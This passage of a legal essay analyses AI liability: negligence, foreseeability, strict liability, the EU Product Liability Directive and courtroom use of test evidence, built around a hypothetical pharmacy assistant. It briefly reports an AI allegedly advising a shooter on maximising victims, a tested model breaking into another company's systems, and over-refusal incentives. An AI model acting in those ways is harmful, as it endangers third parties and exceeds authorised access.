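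This also prevents the claimant from describing the risk too broadly. Everybody knows that an assistant will make "some kind of mistake", but the only precaution against a risk that general is not to offer an assistant at all. That might be right for a dangerous and useless product, but it is much harder to defend for one that gives correct answers to millions of people.

One general precaution can cover many situations, which partly answers Selbst's worry that no maker can anticipate every situation on the road. But the worry remains for failures that no general precaution would have prevented.

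### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to embezzlement, relied on a very broad description of the risk. In the *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), his lawyer argued that OpenAI's constant warnings to users showed it knew its system made up facts. The lawyer compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue but repeats it anyway, and argued that negligence is normally for a jury to decide.

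OpenAI's warnings showed that the company foresaw false statements, but the judge also counted them as part of its reasonable care. According to the passages on Eric Goldman's blog, she reasoned that if releasing a system known to make mistakes were negligent, a developer would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence.

The judge seems right on this point. Foreseeing a harm gives a defendant reason to take care, but it doesn't show that the defendant took too little. Walters needed evidence of a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and OpenAI had not, and he offered none. The pharmacy's customer can point to the $20,000 check as such a precaution.

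The decision is also a weak precedent for cases about physical injury. Inforrm, a media law blog, lists three independent grounds for it, only one of which is negligence. The journalist who received the false story did not believe it, and Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. Loeb & Loeb (2025) note that the judge was applying Georgia's defamation standard, which compares the defendant with a reasonable publisher. A customer who trusts an answer about a medicine and falls ill would have a much stronger case on reliance and damage. Inforrm also doubts that warnings will carry the same weight as people come to trust AI more.

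### Is fabrication a predictable engineering risk?

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that made-up facts are partly caused by a calculable process and are not random glitches. Their example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They reason that if such failures can be calculated, each is "a foreseeable engineering risk" that nobody can excuse as unforeseeable.

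They support this with a very small model of how a language model chooses its next words. It represents four kinds of content as short lists of numbers: neutral facts, correct legal analysis, fabrication, and the lawyer's unusual question. At each step, the model picks the kind that best matches a weighted average of the text so far. In their example, it writes six pieces of correct analysis and then switches to an invented case. This pattern would be especially dangerous because a lawyer who had checked the first few paragraphs might stop checking just before the error.

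But the switch follows from the numbers they chose. They represent correct analysis as (0.8, 0) and fabrication as (0.9, 0.5), omitting a third number that is always zero. Once correct analysis dominates the text, more of it scores about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while fabrication scores about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In their model, any long enough run of correct analysis must therefore end in fabrication, whatever the lawyer asked. Real language models often write long correct answers without inventing anything, so a developer can't use this calculation to predict when a real model will fail.

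Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a deliberate simplification. They apply it mainly to lawyers who use AI, and say only that suits against the AI's makers may become viable. They also accept that courts can punish lawyers for citing invented cases without relying on the model. Foreseeability doesn't depend on the model's calculation either. A harm can be foreseeable without a theory that predicts it, as storms were to a tug owner in 1928, and developers have been warning about fabrication for years.

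A good theory of fabrication would change which precautions are available. If engineers could calculate which conversations were about to go wrong, a developer could stop those and leave the rest alone. Failing to stop them might then be careless, even if nobody could have expected developers to do so before the theory existed.

### The Florida State University suit

The level of detail matters even more when the harm goes through another person's crime. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man on guns, ammunition, and the place and time that would allow the most victims. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI. She said the company "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

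In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, her complaint also alleges that the man's requests, taken together, showed that he might be planning to cause harm, possibly at the university he attended. OpenAI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

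Joshi and OpenAI are describing different harms. OpenAI could truthfully say that nobody there knew about this attack, while Joshi could be right that the company should have expected some user to plan one. Which harm OpenAI needed to foresee depends on the precaution. To have the model refuse to discuss how to find the most victims, the company needed only to foresee that somebody might ask, but to call the police, it needed good reason to suspect this man.

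A duty to report users would also be much more burdensome than a second check on dosing intervals. Suppose one user in 10 million is planning an attack, and a monitoring program detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag about 1,100 innocent people for every attacker it detected. Staff could review the flagged conversations before reporting anyone, but the burden in Hand's formula has to include their work and the harm to people wrongly reported.

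No court has yet decided any of this in the case. In the latest reported step, Joshi replied to the motion in October 2026, arguing that OpenAI can't use the constitutional right to free speech to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In August, a survivor, Reese Gourley, had filed another suit over the shooting (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Even a ruling that OpenAI had no duty would not settle what it could have foreseen, because a court can find that a company had no duty to prevent a crime it might have expected.

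### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Many legal scholars think negligence is a poor way to govern AI, partly because developers can't predict what their systems will do. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if current science can't predict or prevent a model's harmful behaviour, the developer didn't omit any reasonable precaution, so a negligence claim must fail.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. The club won because the risk was so small, but the judge Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they can't do so without substantial risk. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a model despite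 a serious risk it can't control does not escape liability by proving that the risk was uncontrollable. Ramakrishnan thinks that this argument would invite a jury to add punitive damages.

He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies instead claimed that they had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI's defence in the Florida case is different because it concerns what a user was planning, not what the model would do.

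The Walters decision is consistent with Ramakrishnan's view, even though the judge refused to treat the release of an unreliable model as negligent. For Ramakrishnan, releasing a model with a known risk is careless only if the risk is unreasonably large for the benefit, and Walters offered no evidence about that.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability largely because of how each treats a model's benefits. One of his examples is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often, because it pays for the injuries but receives little of the benefit to everyone else. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the information was unjustified.

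He also argues that when a disaster would bankrupt a developer, negligence can give it more reason to be careful than strict liability does. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care, and the company might survive.

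Ramakrishnan accepts that proving carelessness can be slow and expensive, especially when most of the experts have ties to the industry. He therefore proposes a malfunction rule. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful. A dosing interval that contradicts the leaflet would probably count as a clear malfunction, but a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong might not.

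A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness the less often careful companies have one too. Suppose a pharmacy chain without the second check injures 100 customers a year, and an otherwise identical chain with it injures 20. If half of all chains lack the check, 83% of injured customers used a careless chain. If only one chain in ten lacks it, the share falls to 36%. The rule therefore works best for misbehaviour that careful developers have almost eliminated. For scattered errors, it would be fairer to let the jury hear about the malfunction without making the company prove it was careful.

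Negligence and strict liability also both give a company a reason not to test for dangers, because any it finds become evidence for a future claimant. The law reduces this temptation by judging a company on what a reasonable company *should* have known, so a chain that never examined its assistant's answers can't rely on its ignorance. But a claimant still has to prove what tests would have found, and the chain is the party best placed to run them. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or disclose harm. He doubts that this would be enough for the most dangerous models, and wants regulators or independent experts to check on developers before anyone is hurt.

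### Judging after the outcome is known

All of these tests require judges and jurors to imagine not knowing about the accident. Psychologists have found that people do this badly. Once they know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an error called hindsight bias.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Participants judged whether a city should pay for a drawbridge operator, who could raise the bridge if debris threatened to block the river and cause a flood. One group considered the evidence as if at a hearing before any flood. Another considered parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood had damaged a neighbour's property. A third group also judged the case after the flood, but was warned about hindsight and asked to think of other ways events could have turned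 out.

| What participants knew | Share who thought the city should take, or should have taken, the precaution |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened | 24% |
| A flood had happened | 57% |
| A flood had happened, and they had a warning about hindsight | 56% |

About three quarters of the people who decided in advance would have left out the operator, and most people who knew about the flood called that decision negligent. The warning made almost no difference. The participants did not deliberate together as a real jury would, so the size of the effect may differ in court. In a study published in 2001, Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges and also found hindsight bias among them.

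Some change of mind after an accident is rational, because an accident is evidence about how large the risk was. Investigators can measure a learned system's risk directly by rerunning the model. A juror who feels that the pharmacy's error was bound to happen can learn that the assistant answers this message correctly 97% of the time. But the reruns don't correct the feeling that the pharmacy chain should have known where to look. The abbreviation seems an obvious thing to test after the accident, but 5,000 others may have looked just as suspicious beforehand.

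A human pharmacist would have a good excuse for missing one of 5,000 possible confusions, but a company that can test for them with software has a weaker one. Testing each abbreviation 100 times would give a 95% chance of exposing an error that occurs 3% of the time. This would take 500,000 runs, or 5% of the assistant's yearly traffic, and the company would still need a reliable way to tell which answers were wrong.

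Since warnings to jurors seem to do little, courts have to control what jurors hear and when. American federal courts generally don't let a claimant use repairs made after an accident, such as a software update, to prove negligence. A judge can also split a trial so that jurors decide whether the company took reasonable care before they hear how badly the claimant was hurt, though they will still guess from the fact of the trial that something went wrong.

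Deferring to professional custom, as English courts do under *Bolam*, protects defendants from hindsight because the custom existed before the accident, but it also protects professions that have fallen behind. Better evidence often comes from records made at the time, such as test results, budgets, and emails in which engineers asked for a check and managers refused to pay for it. But these records exist only if people write things down, and fear of being sued gives them a reason not to.

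An expert could also test whether people would have foreseen the danger before the accident. In the pharmacy case, the court could have the expert give 20 pharmacists and software testers the chain's pre-launch plans, without telling them that anyone was hurt, and ask which risks they would check and how much they would spend. If most of them asked for a comparison with the leaflet, the chain could not easily argue that the claim against it relies on hindsight. If almost none did, jurors would have good reason to distrust their feeling that the danger was obvious.

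## The case for liability whether or not the failure was avoidable

Suppose the pharmacy chain installs the second check, which catches 80 of its 100 harmful errors a year. The chain has now taken every precaution that is worth its cost, so the other 20 customers will probably lose if they sue for negligence. Each bears a loss of $50,000, while the chain keeps the profit from 10 million conversations. Under strict liability the chain would pay all 20, and nobody would have to work out whether the assistant could have done better.

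Courts already impose liability for some activities whether or not the harm was avoidable. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, the legal scholar Keith Porcaro (2026) gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected no matter how careful the crew is.

### Why make the chain pay?

Strict liability doesn't change the chain's decision about the check, which is worth its cost under either rule. The rules lead to different decisions about precautions that no court knows about. Suppose the chain's engineers work out that a $200,000 change would prevent half of the remaining errors, saving customers $500,000 a year. A customer can't prove negligence with a precaution that their expert never thought of, so under negligence the chain saves money by doing nothing. Under strict liability it has to pay for the errors, so the change saves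 it $300,000.

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. The 20 remaining errors cost $1 million a year, or 10 cents a conversation. Under negligence, customers bear this cost. Under strict liability the chain pays it, which gives the chain a reason to drop the assistant wherever a conversation is worth less than 10 cents.

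The chain can also bear the loss more easily. A customer has a 1 in 500,000 chance of losing $50,000 in any one conversation, and few people would think to insure against that. The chain can expect about 20 such losses every year and budget for them.

The difficulty of proving that a failure was avoidable is at least as important an argument. To show what the model could have done, a customer may need the original version, its logs and thousands of reruns. If the expert work costs $100,000, a customer who is certain to win $50,000 still loses money by suing in an American court, where each side usually pays its own costs.

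The case for strict liability doesn't depend on AI being beyond anyone's control. The arguments from hidden precautions and from proof are strongest when the company could do more to prevent harm than outsiders can show. Some people do argue for strict liability because they think AI is too autonomous and unpredictable for anyone to control. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) disputes this view and warns that it leads policymakers to underestimate how much harm people could prevent, though the paper doesn't choose between strict liability and fault.

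### How far the proposals go

Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, like blasting. The company that hosts a model and the firm that uses it might each be liable for the full harm, and jurors would no longer have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care. His main example is OpenAI's testing of a model that broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in 2026. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

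Porcaro admits that courts developed this doctrine for physical harm, not stolen data. American courts also generally require a highly significant risk that remains despite reasonable care, and don't apply the rule to activities in common use. A court would probably not apply it to a pharmacy assistant that harms one customer in 500,000 conversations, because the assistant is far less dangerous than dynamite.

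In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) supports strict liability only for the near term. He thinks the law should let an occupation set its own standard of care, as doctors do, if the work depends on subjective judgment, mistakes can do serious harm, and society can't do without the service. In his view, ordinary software development meets all three conditions. Training AI models also takes judgment, and even competent developers cause some harm, but he thinks AI is not yet essential. Courts can therefore make developers pay for that harm without much risk of depriving the public of something it needs.

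Choi expects courts to move away from strict liability as AI becomes part of ordinary life. They would apply the malpractice standard where experts still disagree about good practice, and ordinary reasonable care where experts have settled on a baseline.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, agrees about the near term but asks when a service becomes "essential". A judge who decides this too early could set a precedent that is hard to undo. The timetable also seems odd for customers, who would lose the protection of strict liability just as they came to depend on AI. Choi could answer that driving useful systems off the market would also do more damage by then. Crootof notes that courts apply the standard of ordinary reasonable care, not professional custom, to a pharmacist who accidentally misfills a prescription. In the pharmacy case, looking up a dosing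 interval seems closer to filling a prescription than to making a difficult diagnosis.

Others would choose the liability rule according to how the AI is used. In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a no-fault system for fully automated vehicles. More recently, Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation should each govern different uses of AI.

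### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes companies liable for defective software whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

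A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so a pharmacy chain that offers an assistant under its own brand can't avoid a claim by referring the customer to the supplier. The customer can sue the supplier too if the underlying model was a defective component.

The customer has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and whether the product can keep learning after release.

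Avoidability still matters somewhat under this test. Nobody is entitled to expect a perfect assistant, so a judge may have to decide whether one harmful error in 100,000 conversations is too many, and will probably want to know how well pharmacists and rival systems perform. But a product is not defective just because a better one exists or comes out later, so a lawyer who tries the customer's message on 20 other models and finds one that answers correctly will need further evidence of a defect.

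Failure rates could provide evidence of a defect. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers had an abnormally high risk of failure, each of them could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. A customer could similarly point to the assistant's 3% failure rate on messages like theirs, without explaining how the model misread this one.

Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a log of a model's calculations. Disclosure covers only what the defendant still has, so it doesn't help if the supplier has deleted the old model.

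The directive also shifts some of the burden of proof:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
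| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If the customer had named the medicine clearly, a wrong interval could well have counted as an obvious malfunction. The ambiguous abbreviation makes that harder to argue, but the customer could instead rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

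The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover damage to reputation, so Mark Walters could not have used it against OpenAI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims outside product law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

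Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about bringing it back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right Arba Kokalari thinks the EU's AI Act is enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

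### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The directive's development risk defence brings back a narrow form of avoidability. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, and the Court of Justice held in 1997 that it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company knew or what its industry usually did. The defence doesn't help a developer who knew about a defect but had no way to fix it.

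Under the directive, a company keeps control of software it can still update, so the defence for an online assistant probably depends on what researchers had learned by the time of the accident, including any discoveries made after launch.

The chain might argue that nobody could have found the misread abbreviation among so many possible messages. The customer would reply that testing the abbreviation would probably have exposed the error, and that everybody knew language models give wrong answers. A German case from 1995 supports the customer. A reused mineral water bottle had exploded because of a hairline crack. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence even if no available method could have found the crack in that bottle, because the danger of such cracks was well known.

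The defence is more plausible for a new kind of failure, such as the wider misbehaviour that can follow from training on insecure code. A developer whose model caused harm in this way before researchers had discovered the effect might have a good case.

### How far member states have got

Countries can exclude or limit the development risk defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A customer harmed by an undiscoverable error could therefore be entitled to compensation in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that may make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

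National governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

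A customer in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The older national law still applies there, though judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Products already on the market stay under the old rules everywhere, so courts may have to decide whether an old assistant with a new model is a new product.

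### What strict liability might discourage

Strict liability raises the cost of a product without banning it. The judge in the Walters case worried that nobody could offer a language model if developers were liable however careful they were, but the pharmacy chain could afford to. Strict liability would add 50 cents to the cost of each conversation without the second check and about 10 cents with it, while a pharmacist's answer costs $5.

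The judge's worry is more serious for a free chatbot that earns very little from each answer, and for open-source developers, who often can't charge their users or even count them. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists less open-source development among the possible drawbacks. The European exemption addresses part of this problem, but it doesn't cover companies that release open models as part of their business.

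Strict liability can also discourage a company from adopting a learned system that is safer than what it would replace. Suppose pharmacists answering the same 10 million questions would harm 200 customers, of whom only a quarter could prove negligence. The chain would pay for 50 injuries if it used pharmacists, but for 100 if it used the unchecked assistant under strict liability, even though the assistant harms half as many people. The assistant would have to be more than four times as safe as the pharmacists to reduce the chain's liability costs. With the second check, it is ten times as safe, and the chain pays for only 20 injuries.

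At this pharmacy, the savings in wages would still outweigh the extra liability. The objection is stronger for a car company that takes over both the driving and the liability for crashes from its customers. Choi cites Mark Geistfeld's suggestion that the makers of an automated vehicle should not be liable if it is at least twice as safe as a human driver. This would protect the incentive to replace human drivers, but people injured by the safer cars would get no compensation from the maker. Applying strict liability to human drivers as well would avoid both problems, though it would be a much larger change in the law.

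A claimant under strict liability still has to prove causation, which is difficult when people use a system for almost everything. If a driverless car hits someone, the cause of the injury is usually obvious. But a person who follows a chatbot's advice may also have read two websites and asked a friend, and a criminal who used a chatbot to write a fraudulent email might have written it without help. This is a good reason to follow Abraham and Sharkey and choose the liability rule according to how the system is used. Causation is easier to prove for the pharmacy assistant, because it does one job and its errors cause recognisable injuries.

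Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that general legal principles can handle new technology, and that special rules tend to protect established companies. This counts against new AI statutes more than against strict liability itself, since courts held people who used explosives strictly liable long before AI existed.

A court can't make a company pay more than it has. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States handles this problem for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can get paid quickly, but the damage can exceed the cap.

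### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Courts can take a middle course between strict liability and making the claimant identify a careless act. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what anybody inside had done wrong, but the court held that barrels don't ordinarily fall out of warehouses without negligence, and left the owner to show otherwise. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It generally applies when that kind of accident doesn't ordinarily happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

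The chain and its supplier share control of the assistant, so each could blame the other. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's highest court let him use the rule against the doctors and nurses together, even though he couldn't say which of them was responsible. The customer would want the same treatment, but other courts have been reluctant to extend *Ybarra*.

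It is much less clear that a learned system's error ordinarily implies carelessness, because careful developers' systems make errors too. The same difficulty limits Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. If a share *x* of otherwise identical pharmacy chains carelessly skip the second check, and so harm 100 customers a year instead of 20, carelessness causes this share of all the injuries:

80*x* / (20 + 80*x*)

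Carelessness causes more than half of the injuries only if more than a quarter of chains skip the check. If one chain in ten skips it, carelessness causes 29% of the injuries, so a wrong answer alone would be poor evidence of negligence.

The inference of negligence can be much stronger when the error is easy to catch. Giving the wrong dosing interval for a common painkiller on every run is quite like the falling barrel, but a rare error on an unusual message is not. Before applying *res ipsa loquitur* to a learned system, a court should therefore ask how often the system fails and how often customers send such messages.

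The European presumption for an obvious malfunction resembles *res ipsa loquitur* but is harder on the company. The chain can answer *res ipsa loquitur* with evidence that it was careful, but care is no defence under the directive. There, the chain has to show that the product was not defective or that an exemption applies.

### What still depends on avoidability

Strict liability settles who compensates the customer, but not whether the company deserves punishment. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for people who acted maliciously or consciously ignored a serious risk. The customer could recover $50,000 without proving fault, but to get punitive damages would need evidence such as emails showing that managers learned about the abbreviation and refused to spend $20,000 on the check. Gabriel Weil wants courts to relax this requirement for AI and award punitive damages when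 a small accident reveals a risk of a disaster too large to insure, even if nobody acted maliciously.

Companies also have to divide the cost of compensation among themselves. Under the directive, a company that has paid the customer can seek repayment from others under national law, but a component maker is not liable if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Suppose the assistant fails 3% of the time when the chain tells it to answer in one sentence, and 0.5% of the time otherwise. The supplier will argue that the chain caused five-sixths of the risk. The chain may reply that a sound model would have handled the instruction, which returns the dispute to what the model should have been able to do.

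A court may reduce the payment if the customer was also at fault, so it may have to consider whether a careful customer would have checked the leaflet.

The $1 million bill for the remaining errors gives the chain a reason to act but doesn't show what to fix. The chain still has to rerun the messages to learn whether a majority vote would be enough or the model itself needs correcting.

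## Which technical evidence answers which legal question

The customer's lawyer now has 200 reruns, an edit that removes the error, and an earlier version of the assistant that made no errors. A court will want to know what each of these results about the software proves about the claim. Hurwitz and Lu found that judges value a technical standard according to what a party wants to prove with it, which may be what a careful company does, whether a safer design was feasible, or what engineers knew at the time. The same is true of test results, so a 3% failure rate can help the customer on one point and the chain on another.

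### Foreseeability

A failure rate measured after the accident shows how often the model fails. To use it as evidence of foreseeability, the customer must also show that a careful company would have tested the model on this kind of message before launch.

About 100 of the chain's 10 million yearly conversations contain the ambiguous abbreviation, so a test on 1,000 typical messages would almost certainly have missed the error. Testers who repeatedly ran every entry on a list of ambiguous abbreviations would probably have found the error, if the list included this abbreviation. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, publishes a list of abbreviations that lead to medication errors. If the customer's abbreviation was on that list before launch, the case for foreseeability is strong. If no such list included it, the 3% adds very little to that case.

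Everyone involved could foresee that the assistant would sometimes be wrong. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that such general foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties. In the pharmacy case, the chain had years of customers' messages and knew how customers abbreviate, while the supplier may never have seen such a message. The same failure rate is therefore stronger evidence against the chain than against the supplier.

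Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts look for evidence of human fault in the AI system's workings, using its predictions as a stand-in for foresight and its safety features as a stand-in for the standard of care. Suppose the assistant's logged reasoning includes a remark that the abbreviation could mean either of two medicines, and the assistant then picks one. The chain had a warning in its records, but that doesn't show that anyone there knew about it. The customer would still have to show that a careful company would have searched its logs for such remarks.

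### Breach

No test of the model alone can prove breach, because breach concerns a precaution that people left out, such as a second check on the system's output. Experts can measure how much harm that check would have prevented by running the system with and without it. Evidence of what the check would have cost has to come from invoices, budgets and witnesses.

A reference driver or a panel of pharmacists provides a benchmark for how a careful person would have responded. The benchmark covers only what happens after the comparison starts, so a claimant who says a car approached a school too fast needs separate evidence of how fast careful people drive there.

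As Yao explains, California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted on its own. A company may still argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the error.

### Factual cause

When the engineers spell out the medicine's name and the error disappears, they have shown that the abbreviation triggered it. That doesn't show that anyone was careless, and the customer typed the abbreviation. To connect the injury to the chain's conduct, an expert has to rerun the test after changing something the chain did or failed to do.

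How to test this depends on where the precaution acts. The second check reads a finished answer, so the expert can run it on the exact answer the customer received, taken from the log. If the check holds that answer back in 95 of 100 runs, it would very probably have prevented the injury. If it lets the answer through in 95 of 100, the customer will probably lose on causation, even though the check catches 80% of wrong answers in general.

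An instruction to consult the leaflet is harder to test, because it acts before the assistant writes anything. If the chain saved the random draws, rerunning the assistant with the instruction and the same draws can show what this customer would have received. Otherwise the expert has only the failure rates with and without the instruction. If the instruction causes no new errors, a fall from 3% to 1% suggests a two-in-three chance that it would have prevented this one. A fall to 2% suggests a one-in-three chance, which ordinarily isn't enough.

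Removing one factor at a time can also wrongly clear two real causes, as when an outdated leaflet and the abbreviation are each enough to produce the error. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test for such cases, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) compares it with Halpern's own. On Wright's test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The leaflet and the abbreviation each suffice without the other, so both are causes. An expert can check this by testing each with the other removed. The test is harder to apply when a factor only raises the failure rate to 3%, because the factor then doesn't suffice for the error.

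Halpern also points out that every such finding is relative to a causal model, meaning a list of variables and their effects on one another. In his example, no one can identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer using a model that leaves smoking out. An expert who leaves out the leaflet likewise can't find that it contributed, so each side should see the other's list of variables before the tests begin.

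### Design defect

To prove a design defect, a claimant must first persuade the court that product liability law covers the software. This has become easier. Restrepo and colleagues cite *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court refused to dismiss product liability and negligence claims over the design of an algorithm.

Another model's correct answer then helps the claimant only if the chain could have used that model at the time. The claimant needs evidence of the model's release date, its price, and how well it answered customers' other questions.

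A later fix is weaker evidence than it looks, because it proves only that engineers can prevent the error now that an accident has revealed it. American courts usually keep such fixes from the jury, but Federal Rule of Evidence 407 lets a judge admit one to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. The chain might therefore concede that it could have added a check, to keep the jury from hearing that it added one the following week.

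### State of knowledge

Foreseeability concerns what a reasonable company would have anticipated. The state of knowledge concerns what anyone could have discovered with the methods of the day, and it determines whether a European manufacturer can use the development risk defence. American product law partly combines the two, because a comment in the Restatement treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

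The main evidence is dated documents, such as research papers, customer complaints and reports of similar errors in older models. Tests run today can supplement them if the expert uses only methods that existed at the time. Asking a model the same question 100 times and reading the answers has been possible for as long as chatbots have existed, but CHIVE, the automated system that looks for the trigger of an error, dates from 2026. If an expert could find the cause of a 2024 accident only by using CHIVE, a tester in 2024 might well have missed it.

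| Test | What it can help to prove | What it cannot prove | What else the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | That the log is accurate | How often the model fails | Fresh-seed reruns |
| Fresh-seed reruns | Foreseeability and state of knowledge, through the failure rate | That a careful company would have tried this message | Evidence of what reasonable testing covered at the time |
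| Same-noise rerun | Factual cause, by showing what this customer would have received | That the chain should have made the change | The saved random draws, and the cost of the change |
| Counterfactual edit | Factual cause, by identifying the trigger | That anyone was careless | Evidence of who controlled the trigger and what they knew |
| Ablation | Factual cause, by identifying the instruction, component or data responsible | That anyone had reason to suspect it | Records of who added it, and why |
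| Alternative model | Design defect, by showing a feasible safer design | That anyone could have known it was the better choice | Its release date, price and overall record |
| Reference driver or panel of professionals | Breach, from the moment at which the comparison starts | Whether earlier decisions were careful | Reasons for starting at that moment |
| Later fix | That a safer design is feasible now | What was feasible or known before the accident | Evidence that engineers had the method then |

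### A formula for blame

The people who deserve blame for a harm can differ from those who caused it, even when everybody agrees on the facts. Halpern imagines a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets, though none knows which. Only that marksman causes the prisoner's death, but all ten bear the same degree of blame. Ten pharmacy chains that skip the same check are in a similar position if only one has a customer with an unlucky seed.

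Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a measure that depends only on what somebody could have expected before acting. It compares what they did with an alternative:

degree of blameworthiness = (*P*<sub>act</sub> − *P*<sub>alternative</sub>) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

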